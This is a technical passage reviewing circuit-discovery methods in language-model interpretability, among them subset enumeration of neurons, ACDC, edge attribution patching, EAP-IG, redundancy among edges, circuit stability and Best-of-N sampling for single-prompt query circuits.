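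To choose the 12 neurons, Yavuz first estimated every neuron's effect by multiplying the change in its activation by the gradient of the margin with respect to that activation. Yavuz then intervened on the 300 neurons with the largest estimates, one at a time, to measure their actual effects. The group consists of the six neurons with the largest measured effects and the six remaining neurons with the largest estimated effects. The second six were included because neurons that do little alone may matter in combination. Yavuz chose the group for each question using a single phrasing and kept it fixed from then on.

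Overwriting all 12 neurons flipped the answer on 28 of the 32 questions, and overwriting 12 random neurons flipped none. Yavuz then measured all 4,096 subsets of each group.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Flipped by all 12 neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Size of the smallest flipping subset, by question | 1, 2, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 4, 5, 8 | 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 7 |
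| Flipped questions with disjoint flipping subsets | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |
| Additive fit, R² (slope) | 0.90 (0.78) | 0.89 (0.80) | 0.84 (0.83) |

A subset smaller than the full group was always enough to flip the answer. On the *Lion King* question, the smallest such subset had four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. On eight of the 28 questions, a single neuron was enough.

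### Disjoint subsets

A flipping subset is minimal if no smaller part of it flips the answer. Yavuz at first tested only single-neuron removals, then switched to this stricter definition. Two minimal subsets are disjoint if they share no neurons. When a group contains such a pair, either subset can change the answer without the other, so neither is the only set of neurons responsible.

Such pairs were common in Llama and Gemma and less so in Qwen, most likely because of the size of the margin. Disjoint flipping subsets appeared in 13 of the 15 questions with a margin below 4 logits, compared with 4 of the 13 with larger margins. When the model barely prefers an answer, a small change can flip it, so many small subsets can do it. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after looking at the Qwen results and treats the pattern as exploratory.

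On the other nine questions with large margins, every flipping subset overlaps with every other. Only enumeration can establish this. Sampling can show that alternatives exist by finding two disjoint flipping subsets, but failing to find such a pair in a thousand draws does not rule out a pair that includes any of the remaining 3,096 subsets.

One weakness is that Yavuz identifies flips by the margin between two tokens. For the complete groups, Yavuz also let the models write out their answers, which began with the bridge on 26 of the 32 questions. Yavuz did not run this check on the disjoint subsets. Four four-neuron subsets in Qwen's *Lion King* group were checked this way and all produced "Simba", but they are not disjoint, since they all contain the same two neurons.

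### Do the effects add up?

If each neuron contributed a fixed amount to the margin, enumeration would be unnecessary. One could measure the 12 neurons separately, rank them, and add them from the strongest down until the total exceeded m₀. This would find the smallest flipping subset with 12 measurements instead of 4,096.

The effects were close to additive. The sum of the single-neuron effects accounted for 84% to 90% of the variation across subsets, and the slopes of about 0.8 mean that a subset typically had about 80% of the effect this sum would predict. Few pairs of neurons interacted strongly (4 of 726 in Qwen, 7 of 726 in Llama and 11 of 660 in Gemma), but Yavuz ran these models at low numerical precision, which could hide weaker interactions.

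Because of that shortfall, two disjoint subsets can each flip the answer even when the whole group lowers the margin by less than 2m₀, since each subset can have more than half of the group's effect. If the effects added exactly, this could happen only if some of the other neurons pushed the opposite way. For the typical question, the whole group lowered the margin by 1.52m₀ in Qwen, 1.89m₀ in Llama and 1.82m₀ in Gemma.

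Near-additivity supports the use of search methods that save compute by scoring components separately. But Yavuz chose half the neurons in each group for their strong individual effects, so the groups may over-represent neurons that act independently. The procedure is most likely to leave out neurons that work only in combination.

### A group that passes the wrong control

Yavuz had first tried the method on an easier task, in which Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capitals, each with two options such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". Here Yavuz used zero ablation on 12 neurons from layers 14 and 21. Ablating them lowered the margin by 27%, while ablating 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The neurons' effects were almost perfectly additive, with an R² of 0.99 and a slope of 1.00. The effects also carried over to rephrased questions and to ten new ones, where the same group lowered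 the margin by 24%.

Yavuz then replaced the neurons' values with those from other capital questions instead of zeros. This changed the margin by at most 1%, whether or not the other question had the same correct letter, because these activations are almost the same for every question. A neuron typically deviated from its average by 0.12, while its typical magnitude was 2.53. Zero ablation had removed a constant that the model relies on to answer, but there was no sign that the neurons held information about Paris in particular.

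Resampling used in this way is a content-matched control. It tests whether the neurons' values depend on the question, while a random-neuron control tests whether the choice of neurons matters. The capital group passed the random-neuron control but failed the content-matched one. Enumeration did not reveal that the group was irrelevant to the question being asked. With half of the group's full effect as the threshold, it found between 15 and 306 minimal subsets per question, and eight of the ten questions had disjoint ones.

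The groups in the two-step study did better. They were specific to their own question, with only 9% to 18% of the effect needed for a flip on other two-step questions. But copying in values from a different two-step question also lowered the margin by a median of 85% to 92%, almost enough to flip the answer, so some of the effect comes from disrupting "Scar" rather than from supplying "Simba".

### Beyond the preselected group

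Except on the eight questions where a single neuron flipped the answer, these minimum sizes hold only within the 12 neurons. Llama-3.2-1B has 131,072 MLP neurons, and a smaller flipping subset could include any of the others. Searching more neurons could also reveal new disjoint subsets, but it could not remove those already found.

In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) partly closed this gap for the IOI task. They studied GPT-2 small and five models with the same architecture that differ from one another only in random seed. In each, they picked the 14 attention heads with the largest individual effects and tested all 16,384 subsets on 2,048 pairs of prompts, which took 33.6 million interventions per model. The two prompts in a pair differ in which name occurs twice, so they have different answers. A subset succeeds on a pair if copying its heads' outputs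 from one prompt to the other makes the model switch to the first prompt's answer.

At a required success rate of 90%, GPT-2 small needs three heads and each of the other five models needs two. Each pool has only one sufficient set of that minimum size. In GPT-2 small, the set consists of heads that steer attention away from the repeated name and includes no name movers.

He and colleagues then tested each head alone and all 10,296 pairs among GPT-2 small's 144 heads. No pair succeeded more than 46.6% of the time, so three heads is the minimum for the whole model. In the other five models, exactly one pair passed, the one already found in the pool. It is still unknown whether GPT-2 small has another sufficient trio outside its pool, because there are 487,344 trios to test.

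The contrast with Yavuz's disjoint subsets is partly due to the different tests. A subset of neurons has to flip one answer, while a set of heads has to succeed on 90% of 2,048 varied prompts, which leaves less room for alternatives. The threshold also affects how many heads are needed. He and colleagues' five models differ only in their seed, but at a 95% threshold two of them need three heads instead of two.

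Trying every subset still requires sampling inputs, and the more subsets are compared, the more a small sample of prompts overstates the winner's score. He et al. simulated researchers who score every candidate on the same prompts and report success if a small enough set passes a threshold. When the best set's true score was half a percentage point below the threshold, the simulated researchers still reported success 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000.

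Showing that a small set is enough takes far fewer interventions than showing that no smaller set is. He and colleagues tested both claims with a statistical procedure that allows a 5% chance of error. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has 336 attention heads, they needed 100 interventions to confirm that three heads are enough to recall a country's capital. Ruling out all 56,280 pairs of heads took 114,148 interventions, about two per pair. At the same rate, ruling out every set of three heads in a model of the same size that needed four would take at least 12.5 million.

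## Testing or scoring edges one at a time: ACDC and attribution patching

A search that considers one edge at a time needs only as many tests as the model has edges. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, and testing every pair of them would take about 528 million tests. The two oldest families of automated methods consider edges one at a time. ACDC removes edges one by one and checks the output after each removal. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of each removal without performing it.

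### How ACDC works

Conmy and colleagues published ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) in 2023 to automate the most time-consuming step of manual circuit research, the long series of patching experiments. The user supplies a computational graph, a set of prompts with corrupted versions, and a threshold τ. The search then runs as follows:

1. Take the full graph as the current circuit, and sort its nodes so that the output comes first and the embedding last.
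2. Go to the first node on the list and pick one of the edges into it.
3. Remove that edge on trial, by giving the node the value the edge carries on the corrupted input, and run the circuit on all the prompts.
4. Measure how far the circuit's predictions now lie from the full model's, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the divergence has risen by less than τ, delete the edge permanently. Otherwise put it back.
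5. Repeat for the node's other edges, then move to the next node.

Working backwards from the output reduces the number of edges the search has to test. Once a node has lost all its outgoing edges, nothing it computes can reach the output, so the search can skip the edges into it. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes ACDC as looking upstream only from the edges it has kept.

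Step 4 compares each trial with the current circuit, not with the full model, so small increases in divergence add up. A hundred deletions that each raise the divergence by just under 0.01 can leave a divergence of almost 1. The threshold therefore controls the circuit's size and faithfulness only indirectly, and a researcher who wants circuits of several sizes has to rerun the search with several thresholds.

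The rule also removes any edge whose deletion brings the circuit closer to the target. This is why Conmy and colleagues could not recover the heads that lower the correct name's logit in IOI when they used the logit difference. With the KL divergence, they recovered these heads only at very small thresholds.

ACDC's best-known result is on the Greater-Than task, in which the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" and should choose two digits above 17. ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's edges. Earlier manual work had found all 68, and they covered all five component types in the manual circuit.

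ACDC was less successful on other tasks. Two of them used tiny transformers with compiled weights, so the true circuits were known. ACDC did poorly on both with corrupted activations, but with zero ablation it recovered the circuits perfectly at any threshold above zero. On induction, the task of continuing a phrase that appeared earlier in the prompt, the result depended on the order in which the search visited the edges into a node. The manual circuits used for comparison are also imperfect. The one for IOI has 1,041 edges, and Conmy and colleagues expect such circuits to include some unnecessary edges and miss some important ones.

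### What the search costs

Each trial takes a forward pass on every prompt, so the number of forward passes grows in proportion to the number of edges. Each pass also takes longer in a larger model.

Wu and Barez found that ACDC took about five hours on an Nvidia A100 to find a circuit for a single IOI prompt in GPT-2 Large, while attribution methods took less than ten seconds. GPT-2 Large has 36 layers of 20 heads, which by the usual count makes 810,703 edges, so ACDC took about 22 milliseconds per edge. At that rate, it would take almost ten hours on Llama-3-8B, and the actual time would be longer because that model's forward passes are slower. Wu and Barez count two forward passes per edge, one with the edge and one without, although ACDC can reuse the current circuit's score from the previous step.

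### Edge attribution patching

In 2023, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, proposed attribution patching, an approximation that takes less compute. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) applied it to edges in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* and named the result edge attribution patching (EAP).

Consider an edge from node u to node v. Let z be u's output on the original prompt and z′ its output on the corrupted one, and let L be the measure of behaviour, such as the logit difference. Patching the edge replaces z with z′ in v's input and leaves the rest of the model on the original prompt. To find the exact change in L, one has to run the model again. EAP instead treats L as a straight line near the original prompt, which is a first-order Taylor expansion:

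change in L ≈ (z′ − z) · ∇L

Here ∇L is the gradient of L with respect to v's input, which gives the rate at which L changes with each number in that input. The dot product multiplies each rate by the corresponding change and adds up the results to give the edge's attribution score.

Attribution patching needs only one gradient for all the edges into v, because the residual stream makes the input to v a sum, and a small change to that sum has the same effect on L whichever edge it arrives through. A single backward pass, which takes about as much compute as a few forward passes, computes the gradients at all nodes. GPT-2 small has 157 sources (the embedding, 144 heads and 12 MLPs) and 445 places that receive their outputs (three inputs per head, one per MLP, and the output). Two forward passes give the 157 differences and one backward pass gives the 445 gradients. Each of the 32,491 edge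 scores is then the dot product of a difference and a gradient.

Syed and colleagues average the scores over many prompts, take absolute values, and keep the highest-scoring edges. The same scores can be used to select a circuit with any number of edges, whereas ACDC needs a new search for each threshold.

EAP's circuits agreed best with manually found ones on two of three tasks, and ACDC's agreed best on the third. But EAP's scores were poor estimates of the exact patching effects. On Docstring, where a small model predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation, the scores explained only 27% of the variation in those effects (R² = 0.27) and were on average about twice as large. For the worst outliers, L levelled off as the activation moved toward its corrupted value, so the linear approximation overestimated the effect.

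The gap between the two findings makes sense if a rough ranking is enough to separate a few hundred important edges from tens of thousands of irrelevant ones. It also suggests using EAP to discard most edges and ACDC to test the rest. Syed and colleagues did this, which improved the match on Docstring, and they recommended this order for future work. If EAP leaves 2,000 edges in GPT-2 small, ACDC runs 2,000 trials instead of 32,491.

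EAP also fails when the metric is the KL divergence from the unpatched model's output. On the original prompt, this divergence is zero, its minimum, so its gradient is zero and every edge scores zero.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, split the remaining error in attribution patching into a second-order term, which depends on how the gradient changes along the patch, and a smaller remainder. Earlier corrections used only the curvature of the patched component. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole downstream network was 2 to 66 times as large and almost uncorrelated with it. Their correction computes the second-order term with one extra backward pass, and a five-step version cut the error by up to 82% in Llama-3.1-8B. Researchers can also use the size of the second-order term relative to the original score to identify which scores to distrust, and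 correct only those.

### Integrated gradients

The gradient measures how L changes close to the original prompt, so if L is flat there, the score is near zero however much L would change further away. In March 2024, Hanna and colleagues published a remedy called edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which they borrowed from research on which input words matter most to a model.

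Suppose a function f depends on several inputs x, and we move them all in a straight line from their corrupted values x′ to their clean values. By the chain rule, the total change in f is the sum over inputs of

(x − x′) × (average gradient of f with respect to x along the line)

Each input therefore gets a share of the total, and the shares add up exactly. EAP-IG keeps the average and drops the rest. It blends the two prompts' token embeddings in m steps, computes the gradient at each blend, and uses the average in place of the single gradient:

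score(u→v) = (z′ − z) · (1/m) Σ ∇L at blend k/m, for k = 1 to m

The exact sum does not hold for edges inside the network, because activations there do not move in a straight line when the embeddings do. In practice m = 5 was enough, so EAP-IG takes about five times as much computation as EAP. EAP-IG also works with the KL divergence, since the gradient is not zero at the blended inputs.

Hanna and colleagues compared EAP, EAP-IG and exact single-edge patching on six tasks in GPT-2 small. EAP-IG never did clearly worse than EAP. It led by about 0.1 in normalized faithfulness for small circuits on Greater-Than and by at least 0.2 on naming the country of a given capital. On hypernymy, where the model completes "diamonds, and other" with a category such as "gems", a version of EAP-IG that used the KL divergence reached full faithfulness at 2,000 edges, while EAP reached only half.

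Exact patching found better circuits than EAP and EAP-IG on IOI, where its circuits quickly passed 0.8 while theirs levelled off around 0.6. On hypernymy, its circuits fell short of EAP-IG's best. EAP-IG's ranking of all the edges was further from the exact ranking than EAP's was, although it agreed better on the top 50 or so. If exact single-edge scores can produce a worse circuit than approximate ones, part of the problem is scoring edges one at a time.

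Taking more steps did not solve this when Wu and Barez raised m to 1,000 on astronomy questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark. The circuits did not improve, and the average time per question rose from 4.3 seconds at five steps to 237.5 seconds. Another refinement, *EAP-GP* (2025), uses gradients to bend the path between the two prompts around flat regions. It improves the estimate for each edge but still gives each edge a single score.

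### From scores to a circuit

The simplest way to turn scores into a circuit is to keep the N edges with the highest absolute scores. The risk is that some of them lead nowhere. Suppose a small graph has five edges with non-zero scores:

- A → output, 0.9
- embedding → B, 0.8
- C → output, 0.5
- embedding → C, 0.4
- B → A, 0.1

With a budget of three edges, the top-N rule keeps the first three. A and C then have no incoming edges and B has no outgoing edge, so pruning removes all three.

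The alternative starts at the output and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring edge that leads into a node already in the circuit. Wu and Barez call it Dijkstra-like, after Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm, which also grows outward from a starting point. Hanna and colleagues call it greedy, a term Wu and Barez use for the top-N rule. In the example, it adds A → output, then C → output, then embedding → C. Pruning then removes A because it has no input, but a working path through C remains.

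The problem also occurs outside toy graphs. On subject–verb agreement, where the model must continue "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb, pruning removed every edge from EAP's 100-edge and 200-edge circuits. EAP had scored the edge from the embedding to the first MLP too low, and the circuit needs that edge. The Dijkstra-like method doesn't prevent this, because it guarantees a path to the output but not one from the input.

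Hanna and colleagues reported more faithful circuits with the Dijkstra-like method than with the top-N rule, while Wu and Barez found little difference on IOI, Greater-Than and the pronoun task. In Llama-3.2-1B, the top-N rule took under 0.1 seconds for any number of edges, and the Dijkstra-like method took 24 seconds for 10,000 edges and 730 seconds for 300,000. Both groups rank edges by absolute score, so edges that push against the right answer can also enter the circuit.

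### What one number per edge leaves out

Suppose a node has two incoming edges, a and b, each of which carries 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The node might compute OR, f = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b); AND, f = ab; or the average, f = (a + b)/2. All three give 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the corrupted one.

| | OR | AND | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in f when one edge is patched | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
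| Gradient at the original prompt | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Integrated gradient | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Drop in f when both edges are patched | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output with only one edge kept | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |

The first row comes from setting a = 0 while b stays at 1, which leaves OR at 1 but changes AND to 0. The second row uses the gradients with respect to a at the original prompt, where b = 1. The gradient of OR is 1 − b = 0, and the gradient of AND is b = 1. The third row averages these gradients as both inputs rise together from 0 to 1. At a fraction t of the way, the gradient is 1 − t for OR and t for AND, so each averages 1/2.

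Integrated gradients give the edges of all three nodes the same score, even though one edge is enough for OR and has no effect on its own for AND. Single-edge patching distinguishes OR from AND, but it gives the OR edges a score of 0, the same as an edge that never affects the node. Per-edge scores therefore cannot show which combinations of edges suffice.

With five steps, EAP-IG would score the OR edges 0.4 and the AND edges 0.6, because its sum includes the original prompt but not the corrupted one. The version in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) includes the corrupted prompt instead and would score them 0.6 and 0.4. The difference comes from using a finite number of steps and shrinks as that number grows.

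Better estimates for individual edges would not help here. With b fixed, both OR and AND are linear in a, so the gradient is already exact and Zhang and Wang's correction would be zero. Single-edge scores miss the interaction, which *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) defines as the joint effect of patching two edges minus the sum of their separate effects. In the example, it is 1 − 0 = 1 for OR, 1 − 2 = −1 for AND and 0 for the average. Zhang and Wang point out that the number of calculations needed to measure such terms for all pairs would grow with the square of the number of components.

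ACDC does better on this example because it tests each edge after earlier deletions have taken effect. At an AND node, removing either edge changes the output, so ACDC keeps both. At an OR node, removing edge a doesn't change the output, so ACDC deletes it permanently. Removing edge b then does change the output, so ACDC keeps it. If ACDC had tested edge b first, it would have kept edge a instead. Either circuit is faithful, but neither shows that the model has a second route.

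The order can also affect the size of the circuit. Suppose a node computes "a, or both b and c". If ACDC tests a first, it deletes a and must then keep both b and c. If it tests b first, it deletes b and c and keeps only a. Running the search in several random orders and keeping the smallest circuit would be a simple way to sample subgraphs, but at five hours a run, it would be too slow to do often on GPT-2 Large.

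### Evidence from GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues had already found such redundancy among the name movers in IOI. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, looked for it among edges by patching in two directions. Noising, the direction that ACDC and EAP use, starts from the original prompt and puts in corrupted values. Denoising starts from the corrupted prompt and restores clean values. Restoring one input of an OR node is enough to turn it on, so denoising finds both OR edges. But it misses AND edges, as noising misses OR edges, because changing only one input has no effect on the node.

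Chen and colleagues labelled an edge AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising found it, and additive if both did. They then checked the labels on IOI by removing one or two edges into the same node. Removing one OR edge had little effect. Removing one AND edge did about as much damage as removing two, while removing a second additive edge added substantially to the damage. The OR edges into a node almost always came from heads with the same function, and the AND edges typically came from heads with different functions.

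They also compared ordinary circuits with circuits of the same size found using both directions, on three tasks and with 100 to 5,000 edges. Removing the two-direction circuits damaged the model more, which suggests that they contained more of the alternative routes. The difference was largest for EAP. This fits the example, where the gradient at the original prompt gives both OR edges a score of 0, while ACDC keeps one of them. A removal test is more informative when it compares circuits of equal size, as it does here.

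Repeated ACDC runs also varied more with noising alone than with both noising and denoising. For IOI circuits with 1,000 edges, two noising-only runs differed by about 22 more edges on average than two runs that used both. For EAP, the gap was about 5 edges. These differences are small relative to the circuit, and the circuits found with both were no more faithful, so Chen and colleagues describe their contribution as mainly theoretical.

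Patching in both directions does not solve the general problem, because the analysis behind it assumes that the node connects directly to the output. Suppose the output needs two things, each with a backup: (a or b) and (c or d). Patching any one edge on the original prompt changes nothing, because its backup takes over. Restoring any one edge on the corrupted prompt also changes nothing, because the other half is still missing. All four edges score zero in both directions, although a and c together are enough to restore the output.

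Interactions also occur at the level of whole circuits. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) measured them for the IOI heads in GPT-2 small. Ablating the heads outside the manual circuit lowered the logit difference by 1.44, but the interaction between them and the circuit was −2.52. As a result, ablating every head lowered the logit difference by about 1.08 less than ablating the circuit alone, which could not happen if the effects were separate, positive and additive.

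### How much scores vary from prompt to prompt

To find a circuit for a capability, researchers average each edge's scores over a dataset of prompts to get one score per edge. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much the scores vary between prompts. They computed the exact patching effect of every edge in GPT-2 small on each prompt. For a typical edge, the standard deviation across prompts was about half the mean. For EAP's scores, it was often larger than the mean, so the approximation adds noise to an effect that already varies.

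Averaging over prompts reduces the noise in the scores. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 10% of the mean, compared with about 5% if the effects were exact. A 10% error is small enough to separate a strong edge from an irrelevant one, but too large to rank the many edges whose scores lie close to the cut-off, so a different sample of prompts moves some of them across it.

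To see how much this changes the circuit, Méloux and colleagues used bootstrap resampling, drawing 100 new datasets from the original prompts with replacement and rerunning EAP-IG on each. They tested three tasks in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B. The average overlap between two circuits, measured as the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in either, was 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with that overlap share about 72% of their edges. The average overlap was 0.790 for newly generated datasets and 0.799 for paraphrased prompts, although the paraphrases covered only two of the three tasks. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

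They also varied the settings, which made some of the overlaps far lower. For IOI in the instruction-trained Llama model, the circuit from one variant of EAP-IG had an overlap of only 0.071 with the median circuit. These circuits had between 3 and 12 edges out of 386,713 and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts. Because they fail to reproduce the behaviour, their differences are weak evidence of how much faithful circuits vary. The bootstrap result is better evidence, though the circuits there also disagreed with the model 44% of the time on average.

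A query circuit is based on only one prompt, so gradient noise can't be averaged out across prompts and directly affects the ranking of edges.

### Where the methods stand in 2026

ACDC is now used mainly on small models. In June 2026, Makou and colleagues used it to extract 75 circuits from five open Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They attribute part of the variation between their circuits to redundancy, since a search that deletes edges one at a time can keep different edges from a set of interchangeable ones.

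EAP-IG has become the usual baseline, and it had the best average score in the MIB benchmark. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, treat it as the state of the art among methods that intervene on the model. Their alternative, CircuitLasso, records activations in one forward pass and fits a sparse linear regression to find which components predict which others. It matched the accuracy of EAP-IG on small models with known circuits, with a fraction of the compute. However, it does not optimise faithfulness, so its circuits still need testing.

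Another limit is the need for a corrupted version of each prompt. *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes that these are easy to write for templates like IOI but much harder for natural text or multi-step tasks, and proposes scores that don't need them.

Attribution's lasting advantage is speed, which is why Wu and Barez chose EAP-IG over ACDC for the scoring step of their sampling method.

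## Best-of-N sampling: choosing among circuits drawn from paraphrases

Attribution patching ranks every edge in seconds, but the ranking is rough, and a circuit built from it may not work. Wu and Barez therefore make several rankings, build a circuit from each and keep the circuit that works best. They call this Best-of-N sampling and developed it for query circuits, which explain a model's answer to a single prompt.

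Most circuit research studies capabilities instead, because a researcher can generate thousands of sentences that require the same skill, as with IOI. An ordinary user's question has no such dataset. Wu and Barez give the example of a medical exam question about a man with sarcoidosis whose legs hurt more when they bear weight. The model gives a probability of 0.81 to option A, avascular necrosis (bone death) in the hip. A query circuit for this question should contain the connections that led the model to favor A.

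Other methods, such as Circuit Tracing (Ameisen et al., 2025), explain single answers through a surrogate, a second network trained to imitate the model using units that are easier to interpret. Wu and Barez object that surrogates are expensive to train and often reproduce the model's activations poorly, so the circuit may describe the surrogate better than the model. Query circuits use the model's own edges, but their nodes are whole attention heads and MLPs, which a person can't interpret without further tools.

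### Why one prompt gives poor scores

The simplest way to find a query circuit is to run EAP-IG on that prompt alone and keep the N highest-scoring edges. Wu and Barez tried this on IOI, where they could also build a capability circuit for comparison. In GPT-2 small, with circuits limited to 1,000 edges, those built from a prompt's own scores recovered on average less than 50% of the model's performance on that prompt. The capability circuit, built from scores averaged over many prompts, recovered about 65% of the model's performance on the dataset. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because a circuit can score well on a whole dataset while failing on individual prompts. Still, one would expect a circuit built for a single prompt to recover more of the model's performance on it.

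The problem was worse on harder questions. On astronomy questions from the MMLU exam benchmark, EAP-IG's circuits had to include about 100,000 of the 386,713 edges in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to beat circuits made of randomly chosen edges.

Wu and Barez blame gradient noise, which cannot average out over a single prompt, and the neglect of interactions between edges. Averaging over a dataset also hides part of the interaction problem, because an edge that scores high on only a few prompts gets a low average.

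### Normalized deviation faithfulness

Choosing the best of several circuits requires a reliable score for a single prompt, and the normalized faithfulness score is unstable there. Wu and Barez replace it with normalized deviation faithfulness (NDF):

NDF = 1 − min( |m(M) − m(C)| / |m(M) − m(∅)|, 1 )

As before, m(M), m(C) and m(∅) are the results for the full model, the circuit and the corrupted baseline, but now on one prompt. The fraction is the circuit's distance from the model divided by the baseline's distance from the model. The formula caps this fraction at 1, so NDF always lies between 0 and 1.

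NDF can also be computed from the older score as 1 − |1 − faithfulness|, with negative results set to zero. Faithfulness scores of 0.8 and 1.2 both give an NDF of 0.8, so exceeding the model's performance lowers the score as much as falling short by the same amount. Wu and Barez adapted the formula from a measure of discovery methods in Mueller and colleagues' MIB benchmark.

Wu and Barez illustrate the difference with three MMLU marketing questions. Here m is the probability of the correct option minus the average probability of the three wrong ones. The last two columns show scores recomputed from the other columns, with the published values in brackets. The values differ slightly because they print the inputs rounded to two decimal places.

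| Question | Edges | Model | Corrupted input | Circuit | Normalized faithfulness | NDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 2.17 (2.15) | 0 (0) |
| 2 | 250,000 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1.36 (1.32) | 0.64 (0.68) |
| 3 | 5,000 | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −1.53 (−1.57) | 0 (0) |

The circuit fails on question 3, where the model is almost certain of the right answer but the circuit slightly prefers the wrong ones. Question 2 is odd because the model does better without the question than with it. The circuit's result is 0.08 away from the model's and the baseline is 0.22 away, so the circuit's loss is 0.08 / 0.22 = 0.36.

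On question 1, the circuit is 0.14 away from the model, but the model moves by only 0.12 when given the question, so the NDF is clipped to zero. NDF prevents a small denominator from producing extreme values, but it is still hard for a circuit to score well on a prompt to which the model barely responds. Clipping also discards information. An average NDF of 0.6 over a dataset could mean that every circuit scored 0.6, or that 60% of the circuits scored 1 and 40% scored 0.

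A further problem is that, on multiple-choice questions, a circuit can match the model's m but give a different answer. In their main experiments, Wu and Barez define m as the logit of the correct option minus the average logit of the wrong ones. Suppose A is correct and the model's logits for A to D are 2, 3, 0 and 0. Then m is 2 − 1 = 1, and the model answers B. A circuit with logits 2, 1, 1 and 1 also has an m of 1, so its NDF is 1, but it answers A. NDF therefore measures how well a circuit reproduces the model's support for the correct option rather than its answer.

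### The algorithm

Wu and Barez noticed that when the scores from an IOI sentence gave a poor circuit for that sentence, the scores from a different IOI sentence sometimes gave a good one. Best-of-N makes systematic use of this:

1. Write nine paraphrases of the prompt.
2. Run EAP-IG on the original and on each paraphrase. This gives ten score matrices, each with a score for every edge in the model.
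3. For an edge budget N, keep the N edges with the highest absolute scores in each matrix. This gives ten circuits.
4. Run all ten circuits on the original prompt and keep the one with the highest NDF.

This method samples subgraphs, not inputs. It uses the paraphrases only to produce different rankings, and step 4 tests only on the original prompt.

The method of paraphrasing depends on the task. For multiple-choice questions, Wu and Barez had GPT-4o reword the question and left the options unchanged. For sums such as "41+260+303+48+87=", they reordered the numbers, so a sum of two numbers has only one paraphrase and two candidate circuits. For IOI, they took nine other sentences from the dataset, with different names.

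Best-of-N sampling can help because each score matrix roughly separates important edges from unimportant ones but makes errors near the cut-off, and these errors differ somewhat between paraphrases. Suppose a circuit needs ten particular edges, and each ranking places any given one above the cut-off with probability 0.8. One circuit then contains all ten with probability 0.8^10, or 11%. If errors were independent between circuits, at least one of ten circuits would contain them all 68% of the time. In practice the errors overlap, so the gain is smaller.

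How much circuits from paraphrased prompts overlap depends on how far the paraphrase strays from the original prompt. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) measured this overlap for prompts that ask a model to rate something. On one task in Qwen2.5-7B, rewording the instruction gave a 200-edge circuit that shared about 171 edges with the original circuit. This is slightly more than the usual overlap between two circuits from different halves of the data.

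Changing the sentence template can have a much larger effect. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, built a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) found that IOI circuits also cluster by format, for example by whether the repeated name is the first or second name in the sentence. Wu and Barez's IOI "paraphrases" may therefore include sentences that the model processes with different circuits.

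### Two cheaper variants

Computing the rankings takes the same amount of work for any circuit size. But each new edge budget requires ten more circuit runs, which adds up if a researcher wants circuits of many sizes. Wu and Barez propose two shortcuts that reuse the winning circuits from a few budgets and need no further model runs.

Interpolated Best-of-N (iBoN) builds circuits whose sizes fall between those of two existing winners. Given winners with 500 and 2,000 edges, it builds a 1,250-edge circuit by starting from the smaller winner and adding the 750 highest-scoring edges of the larger one that are not already included.

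Best-of-N with a constraint-adaptive score matrix (BoN-CSM) merges all the winners into one ranking. It orders them from smallest to largest and gives each edge two values: a tier, which is the position of the smallest winner that contains the edge, and the edge's score in that winner. To build a new circuit, it adds edges tier by tier, and by score within each tier.

Suppose the winners for two, four and six edges are {a, b}, {a, c, d, e} and {c, d, f, g, h, i}, and the researcher wants five edges. iBoN starts from {a, c, d, e} and adds the best remaining edge of the largest circuit, say f. BoN-CSM puts a and b in the top tier and c, d and e in the next, so it returns {a, b, c, d, e}. It keeps b even though the four-edge winner does not include it, but its larger circuits always contain its smaller ones.

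Both variants gave less faithful circuits than Best-of-N at similar sizes, but clearly better ones than EAP-IG on the original prompt.

### Results and cost

Wu and Barez tested the method on IOI, addition, multiplication, the ARC Challenge (1,172 school science questions) and 1,595 MMLU questions from nine subjects. On MMLU, Best-of-N circuits with 5,000 edges (1.3% of those in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct) reached an average NDF of 0.6. EAP-IG on the original prompt needed about 200,000 edges (52%) to do as well.

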